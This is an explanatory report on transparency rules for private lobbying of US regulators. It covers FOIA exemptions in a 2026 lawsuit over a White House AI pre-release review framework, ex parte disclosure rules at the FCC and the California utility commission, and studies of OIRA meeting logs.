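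A requester first has to choose an office that FOIA covers, and then describe the records well enough for staff to find them. Protect Democracy's request listed six categories of records. Three covered the voluntary framework: its text, the companies that had joined or that officials had invited or considered, and its legal basis. The other three covered the same things for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The letter asked staff to search email, text messages, messaging apps, voicemail and notes of phone calls, including those in personal accounts. In 2016, in a case about the science office's own director, the appeals court in Washington ruled that FOIA still covers official emails that an agency's head keeps in a private account. But FOIA does not require anyone to create a record, so a phone call that nobody took notes on stays private.

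The agency then has 20 working days to decide what it will release, or longer in unusual circumstances. There is no fine for missing the deadline, but the requester can then go to court without waiting for an answer. A requester who can show an urgent need to inform the public can ask to move ahead of others, and the agency must rule on that within 10 calendar days.

The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, and four of them cover most of what a frontier AI firm and an official might write to each other.

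- Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security.
- Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret. The National Security Agency has such a statute, and it can refuse even to confirm that records exist. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington let it do this when the privacy group EPIC asked about its communications with Google after a Chinese cyberattack.
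- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, the government has not had to show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm.
- Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision.

Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, they have also had to foresee harm from disclosure before relying on most exemptions. In a lawsuit, an agency usually has to produce a Vaughn index (named after a 1973 case) that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

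The 2012 ruling on Google would make it hard to learn more about the cryptography warnings of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they told the government about their findings. But a company's announcement does not normally count as an official acknowledgment by the National Security Agency, so the agency might still refuse to say whether it has emails with the companies.

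### Officials' calendars

An agency official's calendar can fill some of the gaps in the visitor logs, because it may list phone calls and meetings outside the White House. Whether the public can get the calendar depends on how the official uses it.

In *Consumer Federation of America v. Department of Agriculture* (2006), a consumer group requested six officials' calendars to find out whether they had met industry representatives while writing a rule on listeria bacteria in meat. The appeals court in Washington held that five of the calendars were agency records because staff circulated them to colleagues, who used them to plan the department's work. The court treated the sixth as personal, even though it was also on a government computer, because the official had shared it only with a secretary. In a 1984 case, the same court had used similar reasoning to exclude an official's telephone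 message slips and personal appointment calendars, but not the daily agendas that staff received.

The ruling could help with one dispute from June 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the flaw in Anthropic's Fable model on June 11. If Bessent's staff share his calendar, a requester could ask the Treasury for that day's entries. A call arranged at short notice might not appear, and the department could black out sensitive details. FOIA still doesn't cover the president's calendar.

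Officials can easily get around the test by letting only one assistant see their calendar, which makes it much less likely to be released on request. Restricting access this way would be inconvenient for a cabinet secretary, whose security team and senior staff need the schedule, but much less so for a deputy who handles most of the contact with a company.

### The suit for the voluntary framework

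Protect Democracy's requests soon stalled. On August 17 the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and Protect Democracy appealed the next day. The science office asked it to send the request another way, which restarted the response period on August 25. The Treasury and the export control bureau missed the 10-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

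The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) for January to March listed 239 overdue requests. By the end of June the office had cut that to 144 by processing 110 requests while receiving only 13. Clearing the rest at that rate would have taken about four more months, so limited resources were a constraint. But the framework was one document, and the White House had finished it a week before the request arrived.

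Protect Democracy sued on September 1, a few days before the 20-working-day deadline, on the grounds that the agencies had failed to speed up the request. It asked the court to order a search by September 15 and the release of records, with an index, by September 30. It argued that the information would be out of date within weeks because each new model went through a review that the public could not see. GOLD EAGLE partly depended on legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. Those protections were also due to expire on September 30, and Congress was debating whether to extend them.

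Outside the court, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The White House did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped firms from sharing models with other governments.

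The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a status report filed on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records disclosing to AI companies the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programs.

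On October 30 the cyber director's office replied by letter on behalf of all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest public account, summarizing the letter and its index.

| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
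| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one Commerce letter to AI firms, identifying approved trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's claims for the framework look the most open to challenge. In August a White House official defended keeping it private by saying that unclassified documents do not have to be broadcast to everyone, but Exemption 1 requires the government to show that the text is properly classified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but a senior official has to take part in the decision. A judge would probably want to know when officials classified the framework, because staff had gone through it with company representatives on August 4. Judges usually defer to the government about the harm a release could cause, and the framework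 may contain details of the classified testing process. Such details would justify removing the passages that contain them, though not necessarily all seven pages.

The government's use of Exemption 3 is also questionable. It relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Procedures written by officials are not clearly that kind of information.

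Exemption 5 includes a privilege for discussion before a decision, but the framework was the decision itself. The government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified and widely circulated presidential directive on foreign aid, and warned against governing by "secret law". Officials had shared the framework even more broadly, showing it to companies outside the government.

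The draft order is harder for Protect Democracy to obtain because it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and Exemption 5 normally covers legal advice given before a decision. The government cited this draft as the record of its legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft predates both programs, and the index listed no later legal analysis.

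On the emails, the government said that officials had compiled the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that firms submitted. Customer lists are a common kind of confidential business information, so Exemption 4 is probably the government's strongest argument in the case. The counterargument is that the emails record a government decision about who may use a powerful model early. A firm's rivals and the customers left out have a strong interest in knowing who benefited.

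Despite the refusal, the index shows that the framework is seven pages long, that lawyers were still discussing the executive order three days after Trump postponed the signing, and that officials were sending firms the names of approved partners as late as September 17. The emails start on June 25, the day the administration's request to OpenAI became public. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies found no such record or their search missed it.

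Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed, as of November 6, 2026. A judge could quickly review the 60 withheld pages in private and order the release of some or all of them. But the refusal came nearly three months after the request, and no pages had been released by September 30, the deadline that Protect Democracy had stressed.

Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would also leave out some evidence of influence, because it asked for the rules, the participants and the legal authority, but not for the comments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent on the draft or the copy that industry marked up with its red lines. Anyone could request those separately from the Treasury or the cyber director's office, and the government would have more trouble using Exemption 5 to withhold them. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that letters from Native American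 tribes to the Interior Department were not internal government communications, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests in a dispute over water. An AI firm proposing changes to the rules for its own models is in much the same position. The government would probably turn to Exemption 4, and would then have to explain why a company's opinion about public policy is confidential business information.

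## Ex parte rules: filing a public note of each private meeting

A records request can reveal what a firm told an official, but usually long after the decision. Under ex parte rules, people who talk privately to a decision-maker must file a public note of what they argued, often within days. "Ex parte" is Latin for "from one side", and lawyers used it when a judge heard one party without the other.

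An AI executive may lawfully tell a senator in private that a bill is foolish, and the senator may vote against it without giving a reason. An agency, by contrast, has to support its decision with evidence and an explanation, or a court can throw it out. If a firm persuades the agency in private, the firm's opponents can't correct claims they never heard, and the judges may end up reviewing an explanation that wasn't the real one.

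### Formal hearings and ordinary rulemaking

An agency must decide formal proceedings, such as disputes over unfair labor practices, on a written record after a hearing, much as a court would. Since 1976 the Administrative Procedure Act has banned private communications about the merits in these proceedings between the deciding officials and any "interested person" outside the agency. If one happens, the official must put it on the public record, and the agency can require the party responsible to show why it should not lose its claim.

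Most federal regulations come from ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, collects written comments, then issues a final rule and explains it. The Administrative Procedure Act does not mention private contacts in this process. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., nearly banned such contacts after a proposal is published, but largely allowed them four years later.

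### The cable television case

In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show, mainly to protect broadcast television. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the commission, complained that participants had lobbied commissioners in private. The court reviewing the limits told the commission to list every such contact. The list ran to more than 60 pages and included contacts involving nearly every party in the case, including Geller.

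According to the 1977 opinion in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, broadcasters met commission staff or commissioners about 18 times in the five months between the commission's last oral argument and its decision. Cable companies had about nine meetings, film and sports interests had five each, and the public interest groups in the case had none. Broadcasters had also told staff what kind of regulation they "could live with". The judges wrote that if the commission relied on such positions and they never appeared in the public comments, the public debate had been "reduced to a sham".

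The list gave few details, so the court could not tell what had been said or whether it had mattered. It ordered a hearing to find out and set a rule for future cases. Contacts before a proposal could generally stay out of the public file unless they supplied the basis for the agency's action. After the proposal, officials involved in the decision should refuse to discuss it privately. If a private contact happened anyway, the agency had to file the document or a summary of the conversation immediately so that others could respond.

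Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but thought the rule far too broad. He would have applied it only to proceedings over "competing private claims to a valuable privilege", where a regulation works much like a ruling between rival businesses. Another panel of the same court took a similarly narrow view later that year. In 1978 the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* that judges generally may not require more rulemaking procedures than Congress has, which weakened the legal basis for the 1977 rule.

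### The coal plant case

In September 1978 the EPA proposed to keep its limit on sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants at 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. It then considered lowering the limit to 0.55. Comments closed in January 1979. Between March 14 and May 2, agency officials attended nine meetings with coal producers, White House staff, President Carter, or Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state. The final limit was 1.2. The Environmental Defense Fund called this the result of an "ex parte blitz" and sued.

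In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), Judge Patricia Wald of the D.C. Circuit upheld the limit. Congress's special procedures for clean air rules did not ban late meetings, and Wald thought officials making general policy needed to hear from the people it affected. The agency did have to put conversations of central relevance on the docket, the public file for the rule. It had docketed seven of the nine meetings.

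One of the two missing meetings was a White House briefing for the president on April 30. Wald held that the agency could leave it out of the docket because a president has to be able to supervise policy and discuss it frankly. But she also held that the final rule needed factual support in the public record, so the agency could not base it on information from the briefing without docketing that information.

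This safeguard catches a rule that the evidence doesn't support, but it does little when the evidence would support several rules and a private conversation settles which one the agency picks. The court accepted the agency's statement that it had relied only on the docket. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants, Ratifies White House, Congressional Input* (1981) relayed an estimate by people involved in the events that the published reasons are the real ones in 99 of 100 rulemakings. Those people were hardly neutral, and their estimate was not based on a count.

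A more serious gap, according to the same commentary, is that White House staff might act as "conduits" for outsiders, passing a company's request to an agency as if it were the president's own policy. Something similar happened in 2014, when the FCC was writing rules on whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The Wall Street Journal reported that two White House aides had run what amounted to a parallel version of the commission, holding dozens of meetings with activists, web startups and telecommunications companies. These groups would have had to file notes if they had made the same arguments to the commission's staff.

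The coal case also offers some evidence that docketing helps opponents. In April 1979 the National Coal Association told the agency that washing coal removed only about 27 percent of its sulfur on average, which made a lower limit look harder to meet. The Environmental Defense Fund saw the figures and replied in writing that the sample was selective and that the Ohio average was based on two companies. The agency still kept the limit the coal producers wanted, but the meetings weren't the only possible reason, because it had found that a 0.55 limit would put part of the eastern coal reserves out of practical reach.

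### When the White House calls about a hearing

In May 1992 a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, exempted 13 timber sales in Oregon from the Endangered Species Act. The exemption needed five of seven votes and got five. Associated Press and Reuters had reported, citing anonymous officials, that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote yes. A lawyer for the environmental groups said administration sources had told him the pressure may have changed at least one vote. The government neither admitted nor denied the alleged pressure.

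The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993) that the formal ban applied to the committee because it decided specific requests on the record after a hearing. The government argued that the president was not an "interested person" and could not be "outside" an agency made up of his own officials. Judge Reinhardt answered that the president has an interest in every agency proceeding, and that no private message is more likely to sway an agency than one from him or his staff. The coal case did not help the government, because it concerned ordinary rulemaking and the court there had recognized that hearings are different.

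The court relied partly on a 1935 Supreme Court precedent that protects independent agencies and that recent administrations have attacked. It also cited a 1926 decision that strongly favors presidential power but accepts that a president may not properly control some decisions made after a hearing. The ban on White House contacts therefore doesn't depend on the 1935 case alone.

Reinhardt sent the case back for a hearing on what the White House had said. Under the new Clinton administration, the Bureau of Land Management then dropped its request for the exemption, so no hearing established whether the reported pressure had occurred.

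These distinctions matter for the June 2026 directive that forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Commerce was deciding one company's rights after Amazon and at least five other companies had contacted officials, which is close to the selective treatment of competing businesses that MacKinnon wrote about. However, the export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's hearing provisions, including the ban on private contacts, so neither Amazon nor the officials had to file anything.

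### "Permit but disclose"

The FCC wrote detailed rules based on the lesson of the cable case. A "presentation", as the FCC explained in a 2011 order, is a communication directed to the merits or outcome of a proceeding. The commission sorts proceedings into three classes. In exempt proceedings, anyone may talk to officials freely. In restricted proceedings, which include many contested license cases, private presentations are generally forbidden. In "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, people may meet officials privately if they file a note. Most rulemakings are permit-but-disclose once the commission has published a proposal.

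The person who made the argument, rather than the official who heard it, must file the memo. The regulation, *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* (eCFR, the government's regularly updated online copy), requires the memo to name everyone who took part and summarize all the data and arguments. A list of topics is not enough, and the commission generally expects more than one or two sentences. A firm that repeats points from its earlier filings may cite the page or paragraph instead of summarizing them again. Any slides or papers the firm showed to staff also go into the file.

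Firms must file the note within two business days. Before the 2011 reform, the deadline was one day. Firms that had only repeated old arguments did not have to file, so they could decide for themselves whether they had said anything new.

If a document contains trade secrets, the firm asks the commission to keep it confidential and files a public copy with those parts blacked out. Rivals can then see, for example, that the firm made a claim about costs, but not the number. This would suit frontier AI firms well, because their policy arguments could be public while the technical details stayed confidential.

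About a week before a public vote, the commission releases a "Sunshine notice" listing the items. Starting the next day, nobody may lobby on a listed item, with some exceptions, until the commission publishes its decision or takes the item off the list. The ban covers even presentations that include all the parties, as the commission explained in the Federal Register (1997). It gives commissioners time to decide without being lobbied and keeps one side from getting the last word. The ban does not apply when commissioners vote by circulating an item among their offices, because no Sunshine notice goes out.

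The rules have significant exemptions. Contacts involving classified information need no public note. A message from Congress or another part of the federal government is covered only if it is of "substantial significance" and clearly meant to affect the decision. Commission staff write the summary in those cases. If a proceeding has only one party, that party and the commission can talk without filing anything.

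Staff may start by asking a firm to correct an incomplete memo, and should report repeated or substantial violations to the commission's general counsel. The commission can then admonish or fine the firm. In proceedings other than rulemaking, it can also dismiss the firm's claim. Fines for vague memos are hard to find in the commission's published decisions.

The commission amended the regulation in July and August 2025. Its list of permit-but-disclose matters now includes applications for satellites and their ground stations, for which private contacts had generally been forbidden. The two-day deadline and the required summary remain. President Trump made a bigger change in February 2025, when he ordered independent agencies, including the FCC, to send significant rules to the White House for review and to coordinate their policies with its staff. A company that wants to influence the commission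 now has more reason to talk to the White House, where it does not have to file a note.

### One meeting, day by day

A December 2025 executive order directed the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on whether a federal reporting standard for AI models should override state laws. Suppose the commission has formally proposed such a standard, and a frontier AI firm wants it to cover fewer models. The people and dates below are invented, but the deadlines come from the regulation.

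| Day | What happens | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The firm's policy chief and a lawyer meet a commissioner's adviser and show six slides | Nothing |
| Thursday | The firm's memo and slides are due by 11:59:59 p.m. | The names, the arguments and the slides, except for a blacked-out cost estimate |
| Friday | A smaller developer reads the memo and asks for its own meeting | The same |
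| Monday | The smaller developer meets the adviser; its memo is due Wednesday | The firm will see the reply by Wednesday night |
| Second Tuesday | The commission releases its Sunshine notice, and the policy chief phones the adviser with a new argument | The notice, but not the call |
| Second Wednesday | The closed period begins; the memo on the call is due by the end of the day | The new argument, possibly just before midnight |
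| Second Thursday | Written replies to the call are due, limited to the issues it raised | Any reply that someone managed to write |

The firm's opening argument was public for several days before lobbying closed, and the smaller developer answered it in person. After the phone call, opponents could have only 24 hours to respond, and only in writing. A shrewd firm might therefore save its best argument for the day of the notice, though an adviser would have reason to distrust a claim nobody had time to check.

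The firm's earlier contacts don't appear in the table. If the policy chief had suggested the whole idea to the chair's office before the proposal came out, the regulation would not have required a memo.

### What studies of the commission found

The rule produces many notices, and each takes little time to file. In the Federal Register in 2023, the commission estimated that 11,500 people or organizations would file 34,500 notices a year, spending 45 minutes on each. The reporting requirement evidently did not stop firms from lobbying.

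De Figueiredo and Tiller (2001), in *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying*, used the filings to examine more than 900 lobbying contacts on 101 issues at the commission in early 1998. Firms tended to lobby alone, without their trade association, when an issue involved sensitive information of their own. This is relevant to AI policy because a firm's individual meetings probably contain what it doesn't want competitors to know. The study can't show whether disclosure reduced the firms' influence, because it had no comparison with an agency that required no notes.

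The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined access to information about upcoming Federal Communications Commission votes in *FCC Should Take Steps to Ensure Equal Access to Rulemaking Information* (2007). Its staff reviewed recent rules, interviewed officials and outside parties, and followed four rulemakings in detail. The commission circulated its list of upcoming votes internally about three weeks before a meeting but told the public only one week before, when the closed period was about to begin. Some outside parties said commission staff had told them about votes early, which the commission's rules forbade, while others said they could not get the information. Those who were told early knew to lobby during the two weeks that mattered most, before the public announcement, when the others learned of the vote with almost no time left to comment.

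The finding is based on interviews, so it establishes that leaks occurred but not how common they were or whether they changed a vote. Since 2017, the commission has removed much of the advantage by normally publishing the draft text of items three weeks before the meeting, which lets outsiders see the date and wording in time to lobby.

There is less evidence on whether opponents reply to the notes. In a later review of the commission's management, GAO reported that several outside parties found the summaries vague. Some firms also filed just before a vote, which made it hard for others to learn what had been said and rebut it. The 2011 reform addressed both complaints by requiring fuller summaries and creating the short reply periods. Nobody appears to have counted how often a filed memo gets a reply, before or after the reform. A researcher could do this fairly easily, because the filings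 are online and replies usually cite the memo they answer.

So the rule works well for letting absent parties learn of a contact in time, at least after a rule is proposed. Evidence is missing that the notes changed the text of rules or reduced what firms gained from meetings.

### Emails and fines in California

California's utility regulator had such rules for years, and the companies it regulated broke them. In September 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. The city later used the state's public records law to obtain emails between the company and the California Public Utilities Commission. In September 2014 PG&E disclosed more emails, which showed its executives privately working with a commissioner and the commission president's chief of staff to get a judge they preferred for a $1.3 billion rate case. In another email, an executive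 described a dinner at which the president, Michael Peevey, urged PG&E to give more than $1 million to a political campaign defending the state's climate law.

PG&E dismissed three executives, and Peevey left when his term ended that December. The commission fined the company $1.05 million over the choice of judge. In 2018 it approved a wider settlement worth $97.5 million:

- $63.5 million and $10 million in revenue that PG&E agreed not to collect from customers in two rate cases
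- $12 million to the state
- $6 million each to San Bruno and the neighboring city of San Carlos

The penalty totaled about two days of the company's revenue. That is significant for a disclosure violation but small next to the amounts at stake in a single rate case.

A related case had a larger effect. In March 2013 Peevey met an executive of another utility, Southern California Edison, at a hotel in Warsaw, and they sketched terms for dividing the cost of closing the San Onofre nuclear plant. Edison did not report the meeting until February 2015, shortly after state investigators searched Peevey's home and found notes on hotel stationery. The commission fined Edison $16.7 million. It also reopened the settlement it had approved in 2014, under which customers were to pay about $3.3 billion. A revised deal in 2018 cut that amount by roughly $775 million.

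The revised deal is the best evidence in this area that exposing a private contact can change a decision. The Warsaw notes weren't the only cause, since consumer advocates had fought the original settlement for years. A search warrant exposed the Warsaw meeting, not the reporting rule, which Edison had ignored. Records requests and PG&E's own disclosures exposed its emails.

State legislators responded in 2016 with Senate Bill 215. It widened the definition of an ex parte contact, tightened the limits in rate cases, and required commissioners as well as companies to report. The commission can fine outsiders who break the rules, and the state attorney general can take commissioners and staff to court. The FCC's regulation, by contrast, relies almost entirely on the lobbyist to report. When both sides must report, a firm can't hide a meeting unless the official also takes a risk.

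### Opening the meeting instead

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and appliances, requires more than filed notes. Its staff generally have to announce meetings with outsiders on important pending matters at least seven days ahead, let the public attend, and file a summary afterward. They must also write up phone calls on such matters, and they are not supposed to use the phone to get around the open-meeting requirement. Proprietary information can justify closing a meeting.

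Under this policy, the smaller developer in the invented example could have attended the meeting and heard the firm's exact wording, which even an honest memo writer might soften. The drawback is that both sides may be less candid. A firm might not describe a weakness in its own product in front of competitors, and an official might not test a half-formed idea. No published study appears to measure whether the policy changed who gets meetings or what the agency decides.

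The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that gives agencies nonbinding advice on procedure, took a milder position in its Recommendation 2014-4. It advised agencies against a general ban on private contacts in ordinary rulemaking, because officials learn useful things from them. It said that after proposing a rule, agencies should put written communications and summaries of significant conversations in the docket. It opposed restricting contacts before a proposal and left agencies more choice over what to disclose at that stage.

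The Conference probably conceded too much on contacts made before a proposal. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), a study of the EPA's limits on toxic air emissions, found that before each proposal industry had dozens of informal contacts with the agency on average, while public interest groups had fewer than one. The researchers could count these contacts only because the agency had put them in its files. The imbalance fits Libgober's explanation of why firms gained from early meetings with the Federal Reserve, and it suggests that a duty to file should begin when an agency starts drafting. Even a rule like the FCC's would not have covered the firms' comments on the voluntary framework for AI models, because the framework had no proposal stage.

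## Published meeting logs in the review and writing of regulations

The Federal Communications Commission relies on lobbyists to report their own meetings, but some other offices publish lists of meetings themselves. OIRA, in the White House, publishes the best-known list. Several financial regulators kept similar lists while writing rules under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. Researchers have used both kinds of log to study whether private meetings change regulations.

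### What OIRA has to publish

President Reagan made OIRA's review of draft regulations routine in 1981, and critics soon complained that companies were using it to weaken rules in private. The office agreed to keep a public record of outside contacts. President Clinton wrote that policy into Executive Order 12866 in 1993, and OIRA began posting the records online in 2001, according to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group.

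Under the order, agencies send OIRA their "significant" draft regulations, often once before proposing a rule and again before issuing the final version. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to respond. It has no formal power to rewrite a rule, but it can hold one up, so agencies usually accept its suggestions.

Section 6(b)(4) of the White House's *Executive Order #12866* sets the rules for outside contacts during a review:

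- Only OIRA's administrator, or someone the administrator designates, may receive oral communications that outsiders initiate about the substance of the rule.
- OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the rule to any meeting with outsiders.
- Within 10 working days, OIRA must forward outsiders' written communications to the agency, along with the dates of substantive conversations and the names of those involved.
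- OIRA must keep a public log of the written communications and of the date, participants and subject of each meeting or call.
- Once the agency has published the rule or announced that it won't, OIRA must release the documents the two offices exchanged.

The agency must also identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion. It does not have to identify which of these changes an outsider first suggested to OIRA, so OIRA can pass along a company's request without the agency disclosing where it came from.

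The order sets no deadline for adding a meeting to the log, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Center for Effective Government reviewed the posted records and concluded that OIRA did not seem to be following its own disclosure policy.

Anyone may ask for a meeting, according to OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings*. Meetings last 30 minutes and are held by phone or video. Officials stay in "listening mode," which means they may ask clarifying questions but don't share the draft rule or discuss its contents. OIRA posts the participants' names and organizations, along with any documents they share, and asks visitors to name the client they represent (OMB's *Information on Meetings with Outside Parties Pursuant to Executive Order 12866*). A competitor who checks the log during the review can therefore read those documents and ask for a meeting too.

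The log has two large gaps. Agencies and OIRA often discuss a draft before the agency formally submits it, but OIRA has treated its disclosure duties as starting only with the formal review. The Project On Government Oversight objected in *OMB Violates President's Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking* that the order uses the word "review" without any such limit. The log also covers only OIRA, so a company can make its case on a rule to the National Economic Council, another White House office, without leaving an entry. The order requires other White House advisers to take outside comments in writing, for the public docket, only while the president or vice president is settling a dispute over a rule.

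### Two rules in the log

OIRA's *View EO 12866 Meeting* page has fields for the rule's number, title, agency and stage, the meeting's date and time, and who requested it, but none for what the visitor wanted. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, traced what happened to two rules after meetings that OIRA had logged.

| | Asthma inhalers (rule 0910-AF93) | Disability and benefit hearings (rule 0960-AG61) |
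|---|---|---|
| Agency | Food and Drug Administration | Social Security Administration |
| Who lobbied | Several pharmaceutical groups, and no public interest groups | Mainly the union of the judges who hold the hearings |
| Document left with OIRA | A request to delay the rule for a widely used asthma drug | None |
| Change before publication | One more year for that drug | A mandatory scheduling program became a three-year pilot, and a minimum yearly caseload disappeared |

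For the inhaler rule, a reader could compare the request with the outcome because a visitor left a document. The entry for the judges' union had no such document, so Haeder and Yackee had to infer the union's views from comments that members had sent to the Social Security Administration months earlier. In both cases the log leaves out the conversation and OIRA's reasons for wanting a change. The match between the request and the result suggests that the meeting had an effect, but the agency might have granted the extra year anyway.

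### Who asks for meetings

Rena Steinzor, Michael Patoka and James Goodwin studied ten years of OIRA meetings, from 2001 to 2011, for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group critical of the office. Industry representatives made up 65 percent of the outside participants and public interest groups 12 percent, according to the Center's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. *OIRA's All-You-Can-Meet Policy in Practice* (Somberg, 2011) reports 3,763 appearances by industry representatives and 708 by public interest groups.

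The study also found that 43 percent of the meetings took place before the agency published a proposal. At that stage, a public interest group may not know to ask for a meeting, and it has no text to criticize.

A White House spokesman defended the imbalance by saying that the executive order requires OIRA to meet with everyone who asks, but the order contains no such requirement. It specifies only who may talk with outsiders and what OIRA must record. Meeting with everyone is still a defensible policy, since officials would otherwise have to choose whom to turn away. But it favors organizations that can afford staff to track every draft.

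In 2023 OIRA tried to widen access to its meetings by letting people request one without first finding the rule's identification number. Its *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094* (2023) explained the new process. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but OIRA still holds meetings.

The log hasn't discouraged companies from attending meetings. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* described a rise in these meetings during Trump's first term. By August 2026, a search of OIRA's *E.O. 12866 Meetings* database returned 8,241 entries. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, kept attending and accounted for 35 of 712 meetings on environmental rules after April 2014, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How big oil is tightening its grip on Donald Trump's White House*. Publishing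 the log made that count possible.

### Whether lobbied rules change more

Steinzor and colleagues found that agencies changed rules more often when outsiders had lobbied on them. According to ProPublica, they also found that 84 percent of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules and 65 percent of other agencies' rules changed during review. ProPublica also described a change to the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on rest for pilots. FedEx, UPS and other air-freight companies told OIRA that extra rest would cost them far more than the value of the pilots' lives and aircraft it would save, and the agency exempted cargo pilots.

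Those percentages depend on OIRA's own yes-or-no record of whether a rule changed, which counts a corrected comma the same as a new exemption. Steven Croley, a law professor, used the same record in 2003 to study reviews in the 1990s. According to Haeder and Yackee, he found that most rules that attracted lobbying changed, but he did not conclude that the lobbying was the cause. Balla, Deets and Maltzman found little evidence in 2011 that lobbying generally changed rules. Congress's auditors looked at 11 rules more closely in 2003 and found that, for seven of them, some of OIRA's recommendations resembled what outsiders had asked for.

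Haeder and Yackee improved on this by measuring how much the text of rules changed. They collected 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011 and used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft each agency sent to OIRA with the version it later published. The software ignored small changes in punctuation and formatting and gave each pair a score from 0 (identical) to 100 (completely different). Agencies had already responded to public comments before sending these drafts, so the comparison mostly isolates changes made during OIRA's review.

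Outsiders lobbied on only 126 of the rules, or 8.3 percent. Among the lobbied rules with complete data, the median change was 11 percent. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more.

Haeder and Yackee found no statistically reliable effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups. The estimated effect was about 5 points per meeting, larger than the estimate for industry, but it was very imprecise because these groups lobbied without opposition in only "a handful of cases", as the two wrote in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020). The data therefore reveal little about the effect of such meetings, and they don't show that OIRA listens to companies and ignores everyone else.

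Companies choose which rules to lobby on, and they may choose the ones most likely to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee therefore used a two-stage model. The first stage estimates how likely each rule was to attract lobbying, based on its economic importance, the length of its review and similar facts. The second estimates how much the lobbied rules changed, using the first stage to correct for this selection.

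This method accounts for the choice to lobby at all better than it accounts for the amount of lobbying. If OIRA already intends to rewrite a rule and companies hear about it, more of them will ask for meetings and the text will change a lot, so the statistics will look the same as if the companies had caused the change. The model controls for how often OIRA had reviewed the rule before and how many officials came to the meetings, which helps if those figures reflect OIRA's interest. Haeder and Yackee call the result an association that "may or may not be causal".

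The score also doesn't show who benefited, since a rule could change by 30 percent in the direction the visiting companies opposed. Haeder and Yackee read the changes and graded their importance, but left their direction to later research.

Despite those limits, the study is the best evidence on OIRA. The disclosure rules made it possible, because it needed the log to show who had lobbied and the drafts to show what had changed. But OIRA published the log throughout the period, so the study can't show whether companies had more influence when meetings were secret. It does suggest that publishing the names was not enough to stop industry's visits from influencing rules.

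### The financial regulators' logs

The Dodd–Frank Act required financial regulators to write hundreds of rules after the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and others decided to publish their meetings with outsiders about these rules, although the Administrative Procedure Act didn't require it. They started before they had proposed any rules, which was unusual. Requirements for outsiders to file a note about their meetings, like the one at the Federal Communications Commission, normally begin when a rule is proposed.

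Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, used published meeting logs to study the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Her 2013 article covers the period before regulators proposed the rule. She read roughly 8,000 public comment letters and went through the meeting logs of five agencies. Members of the public sent most of the letters, but the great majority were copies of a form letter. Financial firms and their representatives sent far fewer, with detailed legal arguments, and they also dominated the meetings. The comment letters alone would have shown overwhelming public support for a strict rule, but not how much more often regulators met with the financial industry. Krawiec's study doesn't measure what the banks gained from this access.

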